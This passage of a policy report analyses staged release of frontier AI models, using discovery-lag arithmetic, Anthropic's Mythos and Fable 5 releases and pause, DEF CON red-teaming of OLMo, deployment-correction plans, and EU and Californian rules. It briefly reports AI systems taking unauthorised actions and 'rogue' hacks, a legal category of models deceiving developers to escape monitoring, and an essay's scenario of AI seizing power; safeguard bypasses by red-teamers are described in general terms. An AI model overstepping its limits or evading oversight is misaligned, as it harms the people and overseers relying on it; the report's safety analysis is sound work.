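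Such a trial can cover subjects very unevenly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the partners held 10 million conversations with the model, and one in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, touched on biology. If none of those showed a particular hazardous skill, then by the rule of three it could still appear in up to 3 of every 1,000 biology conversations. If the public then held a million conversations about biology a day, the skill could appear up to 3,000 times daily. Even if it had appeared during the trial, few security engineers would have recognised it.

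Mythos had a worrying skill in biology. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry genetic material into cells, and designing such a virus involves predicting how a genetic change will affect the assembly of its outer shell. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on this task with unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

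Anthropic disclosed this result on 9 June, along with Fable 5. A planned test had revealed the skill, using specialists' data that ordinary users would not have had. If Mythos Preview was among the models that did well, its partners had been using a model with this skill for at least nine weeks. They would not be at fault, because nobody had asked them to look for it.

General release also left this gap open at first, because Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Users mostly saw the older model's skills in these subjects, so millions of conversations could pass without testing the new model where testing mattered most. Those conversations did show how often the safeguard hindered users. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in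 the company's tests. The changes mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result meant.

A group chosen for its knowledge of biology could learn more. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it would give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. In October, it replaced Glasswing's single group for security specialists with three levels of access, which cover new models as they come out. Each programme gives people access in the field they know best, so participants could still miss a skill outside both fields.

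### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the last stage, the general release of new frontier models, until the company has improved the filters that prevent misuse. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

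In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another and that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that the danger of misuse depends heavily on which safeguards developers build and how they test them.

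Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns about safety and security. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, though an earlier pause did follow incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

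Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, points out that the November announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies. Investors seemed untroubled, and the company's shares rose on the news.

The pause in general release has no fixed length and will last until the filters are good enough. Anthropic says the pause is meant to guard against skills it already knows about, although a longer wait could also give its staff and partners more time to discover others. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait a fixed 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into making AI more capable.

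## What discovery lags imply for the design of staged release

A company can't judge from the discovery lag alone whether holding a model back for 14 or 60 days will do any good. A skill that takes ten days to discover in a product with few users may appear only a handful of times in that period, while one discovered after a single day in a very popular product may already have appeared thousands of times.

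### From delay to harm

The expected discovery lag calculated earlier was 1/(*Npr*) days, for *N* conversations a day, a skill that appears in a share *p* of them, and a share *r* of occurrences that leads to a report. By the first report, the skill will have appeared 1/*r* times on average. The developer still has to confirm the report, decide what to do and restrict the model. If that takes *D* days, the skill appears another *NpD* times. The expected number of occurrences before the developer contains the skill is therefore

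1/*r* + *NpD*.

In the earlier example, a skill appears in one conversation in a million, there are 100 million conversations a day, and one occurrence in 1,000 is reported. The skill appears 1,000 times before the first report and, if the response takes a week, 700 more times during that week, for a total of 1,700. The table shows how this total changes with each value.

| Change | Before the first report | During the response | Total |
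|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 1,700 |
| Response takes one day | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Users report one occurrence in 100 | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Both of these | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ten times as many users | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

A short discovery lag is not in itself a sign that a release is safe. With ten times as many users, the lag would fall from ten days to one, but the skill would appear nearly five times as often before anyone stopped it.

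This model, too, is only illustrative. It assumes that conversations are independent, that *p* and *r* stay fixed, and that the response stops the skill completely. It also counts all occurrences of the skill, though most would probably do no harm, as when a student gets an unusually good answer about a virus. If one occurrence in 10,000 led to serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in the basic example would be about 15%.

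The assumption most likely to fail is that *p* stays fixed during the response, because some people who read that a model has a dangerous skill will try to use it. If publicity made the skill appear ten times as often, there would be 7,000 occurrences during the week-long response instead of 700. This is a reason for anyone who finds such a skill to tell the developer before telling the public.

### What a small stage can find

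Suppose a company first releases a model to a small group that holds 100,000 conversations a day with it, and the hazardous skill appears about once every ten days, or six times in a 60-day stage. If the group reports one occurrence in 1,000, the expected wait for a report is 27 years, and the chance of getting one within the 60 days is 0.6%. The company would almost certainly finish the stage without a report, which would be very weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

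If the company watches closely enough to recognise half of the occurrences, the first report comes after about 20 days on average, and the chance of one within 60 days is 95%. The skill will typically have appeared twice by the time of that report, and it will appear less than once more during a week's response. In the remaining 5% of cases, the company finds nothing during the stage and the skill reaches the public. Even with those cases included, the stage cuts the expected total from 1,700 occurrences to about 87, compared with 1,696 without close watching.

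The length of a stage is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how thoroughly a model has been checked. A better measure is the number of conversations in which someone would have recognised the skill if it had appeared, which is the total number multiplied by *r*. Sixty days at 100,000 conversations a day makes 6 million. If *r* is one half, that is equivalent to 3 million checked conversations. If no one reports the skill, the rule of three then implies that it probably appears in no more than one conversation in a million. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the equivalent is only 6,000 checked conversations, and the skill could still appear in one conversation in 2,000. After a full release, at 100 million conversations a day, that would be 50,000 times a day.

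It is easier for a company to monitor a model closely when there are fewer conversations to check. Suppose its staff and software can check 50,000 conversations a day and recognise the skill whenever they see it, and that users report nothing.

| Conversations a day | Share of occurrences recognised | Expected wait | Occurrences before the first report | Occurrences in a week's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
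| 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 20 days | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 | 20 days | 20 | 7 |
| 10 million | 1 in 200 | 20 days | 200 | 70 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 20 days | 2,000 | 700 |

The wait for discovery is the same in every row because the number of conversations checked is the same. Admitting more users multiplies the occurrences without speeding up the search. More users speed up discovery only if they bring new kinds of request or report what they notice.

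Recognising half of all occurrences would be hard in practice, mainly because of false alarms. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day in the smallest stage, or about 2,000 for each real case it detected. A few specialists could perhaps check 100 conversations a day, but nobody could check the 100,000 that would be wrongly flagged each day after a full release.

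### Choosing the early users

In these calculations, *p* is how often the skill comes up among the people who have access. If they ask about the relevant subject a tenth as often as the public will, the 20-day wait becomes 200 days. If they never ask about it, they won't discover the skill however long the stage lasts. Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview in order to secure software, and there were many subjects they never asked it about.

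A staged release can reveal rare hazardous skills without a large group of users. Suppose a skill appears in one in 10,000 of biologists' conversations with the model, but only one in a million ordinary conversations. Then 1,000 conversations with biologists will produce, on average, as many occurrences as 100,000 ordinary ones. Biologists are also more likely to recognise the skill. Several small groups of specialists may therefore find more hazardous skills than a single large group of general users, at least in the fields the company thought to include. To find the others, the company still needs general users and programmers who build scaffolds.

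The terms of access matter as much as who has access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangers that emerge after release, describes a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit on requests after a long period of safe use. The higher limit allows agent software that had kept stalling to work, and someone uses it to run a campaign against a small country's government. The model is unchanged, but the misuse depended on the higher limit, so earlier stages would have given no warning. A company that adds tools or loosens limits is in effect starting a new stage, and should watch it as closely as it watched the first.

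### Two days at DEF CON

Early users also need a way to report what they find to someone who can understand it. In August 2024, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried this on a large scale. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was protected by a second model that filtered harmful requests. In two days the participants wrote 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

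The reviewers sent most of the reports back at the first check because the flaws were too minor. The most common problem was that a participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure instead of a pattern. Most reports described ways to get past the safeguards, as one would expect from hackers.

During the first day, the organisers added a $50 prize for interesting single examples, below the $500 prize for systematic flaws. This brought in so many safeguard bypasses that by the end of the day they had stopped paying $50 for them. But the small prizes had kept people interested, and McGregor and colleagues believe one security engineer would have given up without them. That engineer went on to win $2,350, mostly for more thorough work.

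The prize for best single report went to a researcher at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, who also began with a bypass. After talking with an organiser, the researcher looked for gaps in OLMo's documentation instead, and found that the model would readily give legal advice and summarise laws that did not exist. The reviewers found the first eight examples promising and asked for 20. As a result, a warning about professional advice was added to the documentation.

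That was a failure of the model, and reviewers could confirm it by checking whether the law existed. Reports of a hazardous skill would often be harder to judge. The DEF CON panel could consult legal experts, but its reviewers had trouble grading examples in Japanese and Korean, so from the second day it required reports in English. McGregor and colleagues think the panel coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds, and they expect a wider public to send reports that need rarer expertise to assess. They suggest that a company unable to review reports about some use of its model should consider blocking that use. On this view, a company should consider blocking questions about virology until it has virologists to consult.

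The company would also have more reports to review. If one in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users filed a report each week, it would receive 1,000 a week, five times as many as the DEF CON panel handled. McGregor and colleagues recommend ranking people by their past record, as companies that pay for reports of software flaws already do. This would save reviewers' time, but a biologist's first report might be read last.

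Review affects the harm calculation because an occurrence counts towards *r* only if a user notices it, the user reports it, and a reviewer takes the report seriously. If these steps have chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, then *r* is 1 in 1,000. If reviewers recognised every genuine report, *r* would rise to 1 in 200, and the first accepted report would come after 200 occurrences on average instead of 1,000, even if users behaved the same way.

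### Withdrawing access

Finding a hazardous skill during a stage is of little use unless the developer can act on it. O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer a plan for doing so, borrowed from computer security, with four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the plan serves to shorten what this report calls *D*.

The company does much of the work before anything goes wrong. It describes the threats it fears, sets thresholds for action, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if it withdraws the model. In one example, the threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous version.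 O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that several people should be able to trigger a restriction, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it.

Shutdown is the most drastic of five kinds of restriction. The company can also block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or filter answers, and forbid certain uses. A quick partial restriction can be more useful than a complete fix that comes late. In the basic example, if a filter blocked 90% of occurrences after one day and a full fix followed on the seventh, the skill would appear 160 times during the company's response instead of 700.

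Companies may hesitate to withdraw a model that other businesses depend on, especially if competitors are ready to take those customers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. Small stages therefore have a benefit that the formula leaves out, because a model is easier to withdraw when fewer people rely on it. The technical part of a response can be quick, as when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's order.

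These measures don't work for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't restrict them, so a skill that appears 100 times a day will appear 36,500 times in a year, however promptly somebody reports it. The developer also can't see the conversations, so only users can recognize the skill, and anyone running the model can leave out the separate filters that a hosted service would apply. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

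A developer can still offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the parameters later. Every hazardous skill that matters then has to be discovered during the hosted stage, because publishing the parameters is permanent. Skills that emerge only when other people train the model further would remain undiscovered at that stage, unless the service allows such training.

### What the law requires after release

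Few rules specify how companies should release a model, but European and Californian texts set duties for what happens afterwards. In the European Union, companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act by following a code that independent experts wrote. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may comply in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement, including model recalls, was due to begin.

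The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, includes all the conditions for a useful stage but does not make stages compulsory. It lists gradually expanding access, guided by monitoring, as one example of a safety measure. Companies that sign must monitor a model after release, and the suggested methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

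Companies also have to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards should help evaluators find skills that a refusal would hide. Companies can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, which limits one part of the discovery lag to about six weeks.

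The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

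| Event after release | Deadline under the EU code | Deadline under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a hazardous skill, but no harm has occurred | A "reasonable" time to update the model's risk report, if the skill undermines the case for release | None |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
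| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

The fixed deadlines thus apply mostly to harm, and they start only when the company learns of it. They can shorten the time between a company's discovery and the government's, but they don't help anyone recognise a skill sooner. The public might not hear about a reported incident, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers.

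Under this narrow definition, the state soon judged that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen the law by then, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. In November, a report for the state recommended wider incident reporting, verified shutdown procedures, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still only recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed their own laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

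Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking it. The law contains no power to recall a model, but a company that promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions would be legally bound to do so.

### The case against delay

All of this assumes that holding a model back is safer than releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026, argues that it may not be. During a delay, the company keeps using the model, including to build the next one, so a longer delay widens the gap between the best internal models and anything outsiders have seen.

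The essay mainly concerns AI systems that could take power for themselves or for a small group. If a model with harmful aims does the research that produces its successor, the damage begins inside the company, and a careful public release of the successor comes too late. Wide release lets many people learn what the strongest models can do, spreads their power among more users, and helps outside researchers work on safety. The essay suggests a limited release to partners loses most of these benefits. It also warns that a public used to weak models would be badly prepared for a sudden jump in capability.

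Its main example is Mythos. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. It generally recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

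The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that faster AI research by competitors may be the biggest drawback of public release. It also concedes that biology may be more dangerous than hacking, because defenders have less of an advantage there.

The first of these concessions covers most of the purpose of a short stage, since a stage of a few weeks is meant to prevent misuse of a skill that nobody yet knows about. People can judge whether a model is safe enough to release only from the skills they have already found, so their judgement can't show that a search for undiscovered skills is unnecessary. The public can also learn of a skill before it has access to the model. It knew of Mythos Preview's hacking ability nine weeks before it could use a model of that class. But outsiders could not examine Mythos Preview itself and had to rely on Anthropic and its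 partners for information about it.

The essay counts SB 53 among the rules that could widen the gap, but the law imposes no waiting period. It lets a developer publish the required safety report on the day of release. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU code also applies to models that a company uses internally.

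A developer could answer much of the objection by also delaying its own use. The essay suggests that models able, or nearly able, to automate AI research should reach the public before the developer uses them for that research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is a small step in this direction, though the model doesn't have to be public when the 14 days end. A stage with a fixed end also widens the gap less than an open-ended one. If every model reaches the public 60 days late, the public stays 60 days behind, although the difference in ability will still grow if progress speeds up.

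The objection is strongest against stages that are unlikely to reveal anything. The unmonitored 60-day stage in the earlier example would keep the model from most outsiders in return for a 0.6% chance of a warning.
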